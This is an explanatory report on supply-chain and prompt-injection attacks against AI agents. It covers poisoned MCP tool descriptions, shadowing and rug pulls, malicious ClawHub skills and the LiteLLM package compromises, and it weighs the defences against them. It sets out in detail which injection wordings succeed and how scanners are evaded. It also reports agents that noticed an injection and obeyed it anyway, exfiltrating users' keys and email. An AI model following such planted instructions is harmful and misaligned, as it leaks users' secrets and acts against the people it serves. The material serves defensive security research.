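When an agent connects to an MCP server, it receives the name, description and expected inputs of each tool on the server. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) notes that MCP sets no limits on a description's length or content, and that agent software copies the description word for word into the context window. Users typically see only a simplified version.

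Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes how the company's researchers exploited this with a tool that adds two numbers and also accepts a "sidenote". The tool's description contained an instruction to copy two private files into the sidenote before adding anything. The files were the user's MCP settings, which often include passwords for other services, and a key for logging in to other computers. The description also gave the model a long explanation of the arithmetic as a cover story. When the researchers used the tool in Cursor, a popular coding agent, the agent read the files and sent their contents to the server along with the numbers. Invariant Labs named this a tool poisoning attack.

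Cursor showed the user a dialog to approve the call, but the dialog hid most of the input, even in the expanded view. The user therefore saw a request to add two numbers, but not the key.

In another experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that sends email and a malicious server that offers a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description claimed that, for technical reasons, the email tool had to send every message to a certain address. Cursor then sent the user's emails to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. It works because all the tool descriptions share one context window, so text from one server can change how the model uses another server's tools. The agent never had to call the malicious tool, so a log of the session would list only the trusted email tool.

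A server can also change a description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull.

### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, built a larger test from 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools. In each of 1,348 cases, they added one poisoned description to a server's genuine list and gave the model a harmless request. The attack counted as successful if the model called a genuine tool in the way the attacker wanted. They tested three kinds of attack:

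| Attack | Example | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Change an input to a tool the user needs | Send the user's email to another address | 46.7% |
| Hijack a request for the poisoned tool | Read a private key when the user asks for the time | 36.7% |
| Add a false rule about other tools | Read a private key before creating any file | 26.7% |

Changing an input probably works best because the model still calls the tool the user's request requires. Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, and OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%. Models rarely refused outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases.

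The wording of the description strongly affected whether an attack worked. When Wang and colleagues put attack texts written for tool results in descriptions, almost none worked. Those texts contained only a command. Effective descriptions also included when the command applied and a plausible reason for it, such as a security check.

They concluded that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. For example, turning on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised the attack success rate from 14% to 42%. Newer results don't support this as a general rule. Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models in 2026 and found attack success rates ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the attacker in 8 of 530 tests and explicitly refused in 223, citing the poisoned description.

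Wang and colleagues only recorded which calls the models made, whereas Shaikh and Montaruli also ran the tools. Shaikh and Montaruli found an overall success rate of 22.9%, but most of those successes were calls to the attacker's tool with no confirmed contact with the attacker's server. A secret verifiably reached the server in 12% of the successes, or roughly 3% of all tests.

Recent models don't necessarily resist prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes described the text as a prompt injection but still followed the instruction. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), one kind of misleading description worked on GPT-5.4 78% of the time, slightly more often than on the older GPT-4o. Its success rate on Claude models fell from 75% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38% with Opus 4.6. Attacks that exploited weaknesses in the protocol, and so didn't depend on persuading the model, still succeeded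 almost every time.

Shaikh and Montaruli also ran the same attacks through 12 frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, and found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any of them. In nine, the attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate, between 23% and 26%. Two did better by accident. Pydantic AI rejects tools with duplicate names, which lowered the rate to 16.6%, and AG2's limits on running tools lowered it to 4.6%. The researchers sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all five. The researchers conclude that nobody in the chain accepts responsibility for the problem.

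### postmark-mcp: a tool that copied its users' email

Postmark, an email-sending service for companies, keeps the code for its official MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025, a developer copied that code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. The security company Koi found that the first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every email to the developer. Recipients couldn't see the extra address, and users would have noticed nothing because their messages still arrived.

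The model could not have detected the leak either. It called the email tool with the right recipient and text, and the tool reported success. No hidden instruction entered the context window, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have leaked the mail.

Koi called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Koi assumed that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, by about 300 organisations, and estimated that it copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day to the developer. Koi described these figures as guesses.

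According to The Hacker News (2025), the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, and the package was downloaded 1,643 times in all. If those dates are right, he published the 15 harmless versions within about two days, although Koi wrote of a tool that can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malicious. The copying had probably lasted less than ten days when OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed the package as malicious on 26 September.

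The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him. That prevented new installations, but installed versions kept working and kept blind-copying users' emails. Users had to remove the package themselves and change any passwords they had sent by email.

### The gap between approving a tool and updating it

Users who installed an early version of postmark-mcp approved harmless code and later ran different code. Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) call this the tool update gap in *Beyond Prompt Injection*. They tested for it in seven agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and in all seven a tool kept the user's permission after its code changed.

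Their main test used a tool that tidies up text:

1. The agent installed a harmless version, which passed a security review that the researchers had added.
2. The researchers released an update with the same name, description and inputs. The tool still tidied text, but it now also performed one unauthorised action.
3. The agent loaded the update through its normal mechanism, with no new review.
4. The user asked the agent to tidy some text, and the new code ran with the old permission.

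The unauthorised action was sending out a test password, placing an order with a test service or overwriting a research note. It succeeded in all 2,100 runs, and the user got the correct text back in 99.6% of them. Across all experiments, including those with other models and tools, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time. Many of the failures occurred because the model called the tool incorrectly, which stopped both the user's task and the attack.

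The harmless first version mattered because the review blocked the harmful code in every round when the researchers submitted it at installation. Most agents have no such review by default, so a real attacker might not need to start with a harmless version.

For comparison, Kan and colleagues released updates that left the code unchanged and put harmful instructions in the tool's description. These succeeded only 20% of the time because the model had to make an extra call. The rate varied widely among the seven agents, even though all used the same model. The model made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code and never in OpenCode. Shaikh and Montaruli found almost no difference between frameworks, but they tested libraries. Kan and colleagues tested finished products with long instructions of their own, which may affect whether the model treats a tool's description as part of its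 job.

An update can also add a hook, which is a command that the harness runs automatically at events such as the start of a session or a change to a file. The model doesn't trigger the hook and may never receive a record of it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, published a harmless plug-in in a test marketplace and then added hooks in an update. Claude Code loaded the new hooks without telling the user. In 1,000 runs across seven harnesses, 77% of the attacks achieved their full effect. The rate ranged from 52.5% in Claude Code to 92.5% in Hermes. Attacks that needed lasting contact with an outside server had the lowest rate, 42%, partly because of network restrictions.

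Both experiments started after the user had installed the tool and the update had arrived, so they show what happens next but not how often an attacker could reach that stage.

### The ClawHub marketplace

OpenClaw, the agent that the compromised Cline release installed, runs on people's own computers, often with access to their files, email and online accounts. Users extend it with skills from a marketplace called ClawHub.

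In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish on ClawHub. *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, a Chinese security company's response team, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven attackers uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account.

Koi published its findings the next day. It had audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%, according to The Hacker News. By 5 February, Antiy CERT had counted at least 1,184. The difference seems to come mainly from what each company counted. Antiy searched ClawHub's historical repository, which included packages that the marketplace had already removed, and it had a few more days of uploads to examine. Dividing Antiy's total by the 3,498 skills on ClawHub at the time wouldn't give an infection rate, because most of the malicious ones were no longer there. Twelve accounts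 had uploaded all 1,184, and two of them had uploaded 1,067.

#### How the skills infected people

Most of these skills relied on persuading the user to install a helper program. They posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers or Google Workspace tools, and some had misspellings of "clawhub" as names. Their documentation looked professional and was 500–700 lines long. Under a heading such as "Prerequisites", it claimed that the skill needed the helper program and gave instructions for installing it.

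On Windows, the instructions led to a password-protected archive on GitHub. Users could open it with the password shown on the page, but automatic scanners couldn't look inside. On a Mac, the user had to paste a command into Terminal, and the command downloaded the malware. Antiy thinks technically skilled people were vulnerable because they are used to installing extra components to get AI tools working.

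Of the 341 malicious skills Koi found, 335 used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It shows a fake password prompt, then collects saved browser passwords, login cookies, Telegram chats, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Other skills contained the malicious code themselves. One that claimed to report the weather also sent out the file where OpenClaw stored its keys for paid AI services. A few opened a connection that let the attacker control the computer.

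There is no reliable count of victims. Antiy found 60 malicious skills still available on 5 February. They had been downloaded 14,285 times in total, but a download led to an infection only if someone then ran the command.

#### User reports and scanning

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, first added a way for signed-in users to report a skill. ClawHub automatically hides any skill with more than three unique reports. This helps once people notice a problem, but users may not notice that a skill has stolen their passwords. A competitor could also use four accounts to get a legitimate skill hidden.

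ClawHub then began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, and with its own ClawScan. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the scanning had not blocked:

- Two claimed to help users of TradingView, a site for financial charts, and installed a password stealer on Macs. They used the same fake prerequisite as the January skills, with a new server and a new malicious program.
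- One put its harmful command at the start of a file and added 22 MB of meaningless characters after it. Many scanners skip files that large. Another security company had publicly identified this skill in March, and it was still available in mid-May.
- One posed as an adviser on banks and brokers. Each time someone used it, the agent downloaded a list of about 60 products and recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission.
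- One had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet to create false demand for a new coin, which the publisher could buy early and sell at a profit.

ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't give the number of skills it examined, so these five cases are little evidence of how often the scanning fails. But they show that the scanning could miss a well-known trick, since the first two closely resembled more than 300 skills from the original campaign. In June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills.

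The adviser and the coin scheme are harder for any scanner to detect because fetching a list of products and making a payment are normal actions for a financial skill. These two are harmful because their instructions benefit the publisher at the user's expense, and a scanner can't find that by looking for known malware.

### Skills that contain no harmful code

A code scanner looks for features common in malicious programs, such as functions that run downloaded text, commands that send data out, or strings that look like passwords. It finds them by matching known patterns or parsing the program's syntax. Ordinary prose has none of these features, but an agent can turn it into a program on the user's computer after the scan is over.

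In *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an attack from 12 skills that described harmful actions as office routines or compliance rules. One presented stealing a computer's environment variables, where developers often keep keys and passwords, as a routine report on the machine's state. The attacker's network address was also written in words and split into pieces. When a user asked for help with an ordinary programming task, the agent read the rule, wrote a program to comply with it and ran that program.

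They tried each skill with 50 ordinary tasks, using three models in OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex. The ranges below cover the three agents:

| Model | All the targeted secrets leaked | Attacker's program ran |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44–78% | 5–47% |
| GLM-5 | 38–63% | 3–52% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 28–42% | 62–67% |

The vague wording that hid the attack from scanners sometimes also made the instructions too unclear for the model to carry out fully. MiniMax-M2.7 often contacted the attacker's server but sent harmless details, such as the computer's name, because it had not identified which data the skill was meant to steal. In other cases, the model refused on the grounds that downloading and running unknown code was a classic attack.

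Liu and colleagues tested the skills with two scanners, SkillScan, which looks for suspicious patterns in code and instructions, and LLM Guard, which uses a set of trained classifiers. The scanners detected between 62% and 99.8% of the skills from two older attacks that put code in the skill, but none of the prose skills.

That result is striking, but it rests on only 12 texts and two scanners. Neither scanner uses a capable model to read the whole skill and work out what an agent would do with it. Liu and colleagues recommend something close to this, in which each publisher declares what a skill may access and a separate, isolated model checks whether the instructions go beyond that. They didn't test the proposal, and a publisher could write a declaration broad enough to cover the theft.

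They also argue that models with more safety training are easier to deceive this way because they tend to follow compliance rules. Three models are too few to support this claim. GPT-5.4 mini leaked secrets most often, but it refused to run the attacker's program far more often than MiniMax-M2.7 did.

### What the defences would have stopped

**Fixing a version by its hash** prevents a later update from using the permission given to the approved version. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes it. The harness records the hash of the approved version and refuses to run anything else. This would have protected anyone who had installed an early version of postmark-mcp, but not someone who first installed version 1.0.16.

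The hash used to pin a tool's version has to cover the code and the packages it depends on. Invariant Labs suggested hashing the tool's description, which would catch a rug pull, but both postmark-mcp and the updates in Kan and colleagues' tests could do harm without changing the description. Users also can't calculate the hash of code that runs on someone else's server, and a hash doesn't cover material a tool downloads while running. The financial adviser skill on ClawHub fetched its list of products at every use, so the publisher could change its recommendations without changing the skill. The main drawback of pinning a version is that security fixes also have to wait for approval.

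**Asking for approval again when something changes** lets users have updates, provided the request shows what is new. "Version 1.0.16 adds a blind copy to every email" would have alerted most people, while "postmark-mcp has an update" would not. Hooks are a good place to start, because a harness can easily display a newly added command. People stop reading frequent requests, so a company may do better to have one person review each update for everyone.

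**Checking the publisher's identity.** Postmark had not published its server on npm before the incident, so checking whether the package came from Postmark would have exposed the copy. Identity checks are less useful when the publisher is not well known. The developer of postmark-mcp seemed to be using his real name and had 31 other packages on npm. On ClawHub, a week-old GitHub account was almost no evidence of who the publisher was. Limiting uploads from new accounts would have slowed the campaign considerably, because two accounts uploaded 90% of the malicious skills Antiy counted. Identity checks also fail when an attacker takes over an established package, as happened with LiteLLM.

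**Scanning.** Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner for poisoned descriptions and rug pulls ten days after the company's warning. Researchers have since measured how well several kinds of scanning work. The first row below comes from Shaikh and Montaruli and the rest from Kan and colleagues:

| Method | Harmful items stopped | Honest items stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Searching tool descriptions for suspicious patterns | 20 of 45 | 7.2% of 125 |
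| Rejecting updates that differ much from the old file, strict setting | 3 of 3 | 22 of 40 |
| The same, lenient setting | 1 of 3 | 0 of 40 |
| Review of readable code by a language model | 98.3% | 0 of 100 |
| The same, with disguised code | 6.7% | 7 of 100 |
| Running the tool in a sandbox and watching what it does | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Searching tool descriptions misses more than half of the attacks and could produce about 216 false alarms in a marketplace with 3,000 legitimate tools. Measuring how much a file has changed is no better, because legitimate updates can be large and a harmful one can be as small as the single line needed in postmark-mcp.

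Review by a language model did very well until the researchers disguised the code with a commercial tool that makes programs hard to read. A marketplace could refuse all disguised code. NVIDIA's SkillSpector came close to doing so and stopped all three disguised attacks, but it also stopped all 20 legitimate updates disguised the same way. Companies sometimes disguise code to protect their work, so a ban would exclude some legitimate publishers, but that seems acceptable for tools that run with a user's full access.

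Antivirus software does not reliably stop malicious plug-in updates. Microsoft Defender caught none of them in Li and colleagues' tests, and three other defences together missed 47.5%.

Running the tool in a sandbox gave the best results and still worked on disguised code. Kan and colleagues consider it slow for repeated checks, because in one test it took 113 seconds per check, against 18 for code review. Each check cost less than one US cent, which a marketplace could probably afford. A more serious weakness is that the sandbox reveals only what the tool does during the test. The researchers wrote one update that detected the sandbox and did no harm inside it, and another that did harm only when it received certain text.

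Isolating each tool limits the harm a malicious update can do. A text-tidying tool, for example, doesn't need the network or the user's other files. If it runs in a sandbox without access to either, an update can't steal a password or place an order, even if nobody has detected the change. The same restriction would have kept the fake weather skill's script away from OpenClaw's keys. Kan and colleagues recommend combining isolation with hashes, because a hash can confirm which code is running but not whether it is safe.

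Isolating a tool helps less when the theft uses access the tool needs. The postmark-mcp server had to read emails and pass them to Postmark for delivery, and the stolen copies went out the same way. Only a rule restricting recipients, enforced by something outside the tool such as the email service, could have stopped them.

Running each tool in its own sandbox doesn't isolate the tools' descriptions either, because the model still reads them together. Cursor would have misdirected the user's email even if the poisoned adding tool had been fully sandboxed. The harness can reduce this risk by loading only the tools that a task needs, so that an agent sending email never reads the adding tool's description. However, the harness then has to work out in advance which tools a request will require.

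Skills are the hardest to isolate because their instructions direct the agent itself. A harness can sandbox a skill's scripts, but a program that the agent writes after reading the skill runs with whatever access the agent has. The remaining option is to restrict the whole agent, for example by running OpenClaw on a separate computer with no wallet, saved passwords or main email account. However, many people install OpenClaw so that it can use those accounts for them.

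## LiteLLM: one AI gateway compromised twice in 2026

In 2026 attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the most popular open-source AI gateway. They used a stolen publishing token in March and the project's own release system in October. An AI gateway handles everything an organisation sends to its language models and stores the access keys for them, whereas the postmark-mcp server handled its users' outgoing email.

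### What a gateway holds

LiteLLM accepts requests in OpenAI's format and translates them for more than 100 language models. A developer can install it as a library inside one program or run it as a proxy, a server that many programs share. For example, a company with accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can store the three providers' keys in the proxy and give each team its own LiteLLM key. When a team's program sends a request, the proxy checks the team's key, records the cost, adds the right provider's key and forwards the request. The company can switch models without rewriting its programs, and no team has to handle a provider's key.

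However, anyone who takes over the proxy gets all three keys. A thief can then run models at the company's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. The machine that runs LiteLLM often also holds cloud credentials and database passwords. The security company Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of cloud environments (*Three's a Crowd*, 2026).

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of about 3,000 LiteLLM proxies on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key, which gives full control of the proxy, or required no login. The researchers also found a flaw that let them open a session with a made-up token, and confirmed that it worked on hundreds of public proxies. A second flaw let a logged-in user run code on the server with full rights.

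### March: a security scanner leaks a publishing token

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. It reached LiteLLM in four steps:

1. Aqua disclosed a first breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it took several days and didn't revoke all the old ones at once. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua thinks the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials.
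2. On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP moved Trivy's version tags to malicious code. A tag is a label such as "version 2", and anyone with enough access to a project can make it point to different code.
3. LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy without fixing its version, as HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains. The malicious scanner found LiteLLM's publishing token on the runner and sent it to the attackers. The token gave access to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages.
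4. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 straight to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they bypassed the official release process and that the code on GitHub was clean.

The attacker gained access to LiteLLM's pipeline through a security tool that developers had added, and no language model was involved. Cline's attacker probably gained access through an agent that read text from strangers.

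People disagree about whether TeamPCP wanted LiteLLM in particular. HackerNoon's writer thinks the group deliberately attacked a package with access to so many keys. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Kiran Raj of the security company Endor Labs also calls the pattern deliberate, since the group kept choosing tools that run near valuable credentials. Trend Micro, another security company, thinks the campaign didn't specifically target AI and affected LiteLLM incidentally. The route through Trivy fits that view, because the attackers could steal tokens from any project that ran the scanner. But they may still have chosen LiteLLM from among the projects whose tokens they stole.

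### How a startup file runs code

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file that runs the proxy, so it took effect only when a program imported that file. Version 1.82.8 also contained a startup file named `litellm_init.pth`, which ran whether or not anyone used LiteLLM.

Whenever Python starts, it reads every `.pth` file in the folder where it keeps installed packages. These files usually list extra folders where Python should look for code. But Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import", and such a line can launch another program.

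Suppose an analyst who has never heard of LiteLLM installs an agent framework that depends on it. When she runs a short script to sort a spreadsheet, Python reads the `.pth` file and launches the malware before running any of her code. The malware then collects login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from her computer.

The attackers made a mistake with this file. It launched a second Python process to steal data, but that process read the same file and launched a third, and so on until the computer stopped working. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, reported the malware after this happened to his machine. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* argues that with better code the theft would have gone unnoticed. That may overstate it, since researchers regularly scan new PyPI packages, but the malware would probably have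 stayed online longer.

### How many installations the March attack reached

PyPI's administrators can see how often people download a package and when they themselves quarantine it, which blocks further downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives these figures for the March attack:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| First report to quarantine | 1 hour 12 minutes |
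| Total time online | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Downloads of the malicious versions | over 119,000 |
| Usual LiteLLM installs | 15–20 million a week |

A week has 10,080 minutes. The middle of PyPI's range, 17.5 million installs a week, therefore comes to about 1,700 a minute. At that rate, the number of LiteLLM installs to expect during the attack is

$$152 \text{ minutes}\times 1{,}700 \approx 258{,}000$$

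and the share that received a malicious version is

$$\frac{119{,}000}{258{,}000}\approx 46\%$$

PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installs were unpinned, meaning that the user had not fixed a version and so got the newest one. The estimate is rough because it uses a weekly average download rate, and the attack took place on a Tuesday. Trend Micro reports 3.4 million downloads for one day around that time, which would put the share at about a third. The 119,000 downloads include build servers that install the same package many times a day, so the number of victims was smaller.

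LiteLLM says the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes. At 1,700 installs a minute, that would be about 68,000 installs across all versions, well below the 119,000 downloads that PyPI recorded for the malicious versions alone. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, McMahon's public warning came at 11:48 UTC, 29 minutes after that 40-minute window would have ended.

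PyPI's figure fits the other evidence better. It puts the first report at 11:58, ten minutes after McMahon's warning, and the quarantine at 13:11, counting from the upload at 10:39. Wiz gives a third window, from about 8:30 to 11:25. For anyone checking their own systems, the longer window in LiteLLM's advice to users, 10:39 to 16:00, is the better one to use.

LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the proxy and everything it needs, was unaffected because its build used fixed versions.

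### October: a key that nobody revoked

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process, as Dholakia describes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. Security scans and tests ran in isolated environments, and releases came from a separate repository (a project's store of code on GitHub). LiteLLM also signed its Docker images and, like Cline, adopted trusted publishing, which replaces the permanent publishing token with a short-lived credential for each run. Normally, one engineer started a release, and a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it.

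On 21 October 2026, this system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives LiteLLM's account of how it happened.

On 27 May someone at LiteLLM committed a settings file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's own installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, which runs coding agents that propose changes to projects on GitHub. LiteLLM noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, which kept working for more than four months.

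The platform needed a GitHub token to propose changes, and LiteLLM used one from the account of the person who owned its whole GitHub organisation. A suitable token would have belonged to a separate account and worked only on the projects the agents edited. Jensen and Wang call the platform experimental, although Dholakia and Jaffer had described it in *May Townhall Updates* as the company's "biggest bet yet".

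On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the owner's token, which gave full control over every LiteLLM repository. Two-factor authentication didn't prevent this, because GitHub issues such tokens after the owner has passed that check and doesn't repeat it before sensitive changes. The attacker then added workflows to internal repositories, used them to send out any secrets the workflows could reach, and so obtained tokens from two more engineers.

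The attacker next tried to make the release repository fetch LiteLLM's code from Berri-AI/litellm, a repository whose name differs from the genuine BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen. The approval rules blocked this change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.

That second approval should have required the office device. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, because it was publishing bug fixes for older versions more often than usual. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have changed the rule anyway with the owner's token. They think the attacker used separate accounts to make the activity look normal.

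The release reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI had blocked it by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20, partly because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

#### The first account and the later one

Early press reports explain the theft differently. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), published the day after the attack, relied on LiteLLM's first account. At the time, LiteLLM believed that the attacker had got into an internal gateway, perhaps through a recently patched flaw, and found the GitHub tokens in its logs. The company had seen Claude Code include a user's GitHub token in a response in certain situations, and a gateway that logs responses would log the token too.

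On 23 October, LiteLLM (2026) added a notice that parts of this account were inaccurate or incomplete, but didn't specify which parts. Jensen and Wang don't mention logs. They write that the owner's token came from the agent platform and the other two came from the attacker's workflows.

Logs are still a risk for anyone who runs a gateway. In March, LiteLLM fixed a separate bug that could write users' API keys into its spending logs, where administrators could read them.

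### What the attackers got

In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another firm, CloudSEK, also counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations. A domain may be linked only because one employee's computer held a password for it, so this isn't a count of companies the attackers broke into.

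Wiz put PyPI downloads of the October release at about 49,000, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). By then LiteLLM had about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 2,280 a minute, and Wiz's times put the release online for 101 minutes. The same arithmetic as for March gives

$$\frac{49{,}000}{101\times 2{,}280}\approx 21\%$$

In March the estimate was 46%. More users may have pinned their versions or delayed updates after the first attack, though the time of day could also explain part of the difference. The October figure leaves out Docker images, which were malicious this time.

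The October malware again ran whenever Python started, using a `.pth` file and a second startup file that Python loads automatically, `sitecustomize.py`. Uninstalling LiteLLM with pip, the usual program for installing and removing Python packages, would have run the malware again, because pip is itself written in Python. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports the company's advice to delete the files directly before uninstalling.

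The malware collected the login files of Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor as well as cloud credentials and browser passwords. It also tried to read the provider keys in the proxy's database, though researchers don't know how often that worked. About four and a half hours after the first theft, Wiz saw the attacker testing AWS credentials and checking whether they gave access to AI models on Amazon's Bedrock service. In a few cases the attacker then listed the victim's user accounts and permissions.

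The attacker's interest in model access suggests that the October attacker targeted the gateway deliberately, whatever TeamPCP intended in March. Inside LiteLLM's own systems, too, the attacker mainly searched for keys to model providers. Ankura (2026) reports that nobody has established a link between the two attacks.

### Why the March repairs failed

LiteLLM's repairs would probably have stopped a second attack like the first, because the scanner no longer ran alongside the release job and there was no permanent publishing token to steal. In October, however, the attacker worked through the release process, using the owner's token, which gave control over that process and the rules meant to protect it.

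The restriction on approvals did force the attacker to override the rules openly. An alarm on that override, sent to several people, might have given LiteLLM time to stop the release. A stronger measure would be to put one approval outside GitHub, for example by requiring a physical key before PyPI makes a new version available. A GitHub owner couldn't switch that off, but every release would have to wait for the person with the key, and LiteLLM had just relaxed its own rule to avoid such a wait.

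The table compares the main defences in the two attacks.

| Defence | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version with a hash | Protected users who had one | Protected users who had one |
| Three-day wait before installing | Would have blocked both versions | Would have blocked the release |
| Trusted publishing | Would have left no permanent token to steal | Already in use; published the malware |
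| Signature check | Could have shown that the release was unofficial | Would have passed the malicious images |
| Keyless signing | Same as an ordinary signature | Would probably have passed them too |
| Prompt revocation of exposed keys | Might have stopped the attack at Aqua | Would have closed the attacker's route |

### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a file by using a secret key to calculate a short code, called a signature, from the file's contents. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the signer had permission, that the file came from the source code developers reviewed, or that the program is safe.

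Signing helps when an attacker publishes from outside the normal process, as in March. PyPI notes that trusted publishing can attach a signed record of the workflow that produced a release, so users can notice when a release lacks one. In October, the genuine workflow signed the malicious images, so users who checked the signature would have been more confident about installing them.

LiteLLM changed its signing key two days after the October attack, then switched to keyless signing on 15 November. Anyone who copies a stored key can sign files on their own computer. Keyless signing leaves no lasting key to steal, because the workflow proves its identity for each release and gets a short-lived certificate.

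But Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) tells users to check that the certificate names the workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository, which the attacker took over in October. If someone took over the repository again, the certificate would name the expected workflow and the malicious image would pass this check.

Checking where the code came from would have worked better. The security company Socket found that the build record for the October image listed the lookalike repository, with its extra hyphen, as the source. An automatic check for the exact name would have rejected the image. An attacker with the owner's token could bypass this check by putting the malware in the real repository, but other developers could then have seen it. In October, the code on GitHub looked clean throughout.

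### Fixing versions and waiting

Pinning packages to fixed versions protected people in both attacks. According to LangWatch's *A note on the LiteLLM vulnerability* (2026), lock files kept the company from installing the March release. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package a program uses, including those installed only because another package needs them. PyPI warns that a plain list of version numbers isn't enough, because it has no hashes.

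LiteLLM could have protected itself from Trivy the same way, but only by using a hash. TeamPCP had moved Trivy's version tags, so a pipeline that specified a tag could still have fetched the malicious code. Docker has a similar problem with names such as "latest", which are supposed to move to each new release. In October, "latest" pointed to the malicious image for more than two hours.

Pinning a version protects users only until they update, and a waiting period helps them choose when to update. PyPI suggests telling the installer to ignore any release less than three days old. Both LiteLLM attacks lasted under three hours, so even a one-day wait would have been enough to avoid them. GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese company whose service holds back PyPI releases for three days, reported no harm to its users in October, according to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体*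 (2026).

Waiting three days to install a new version helps only if someone finds the malware in that time. In March, the first warning came from a person whose computer crashed after they installed the new version. If everyone waited, nobody would discover malware this way during those three days, and detection would depend on the companies that scan new releases. Malware that did nothing for a week would also be more likely to go unnoticed until the wait was over.

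Waiting also delays security fixes, which has become more dangerous. LiteLLM (2026) explains that anyone can now ask an AI model to compare a new release with the previous one to find the flaw it fixes. The company assumes attacks begin as soon as a fix comes out, rather than after the public warning, as they used to. On 6 October it had finished a fix for a flaw that let a stranger become an administrator of some customers' proxies. A customer who waited three days after a public release to install the fix would have given attackers three days to use that flaw.

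PyPI's answer is to exempt security updates, as the updating tools Dependabot and Renovate already do by default. LiteLLM tried giving the fix to paying customers through a private registry three weeks before releasing it publicly. Those customers could update before attackers were able to compare the fixed and unfixed versions, and the malicious October release didn't reach the private registry. But LiteLLM had to build every release twice and struggled to make sure customers had installed the fix. It is still considering how to include users of the free version, although this flaw affected only paying customers.

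Given the two attacks, I think most users should wait about a day before installing a new release, but install fixes for known flaws quickly.

### Short-lived credentials and revocation

Trusted publishing would have made the March theft much harder if LiteLLM had also kept the scanner out of the release job. It did not prevent the October compromise, because the attacker controlled the workflow that PyPI trusted.

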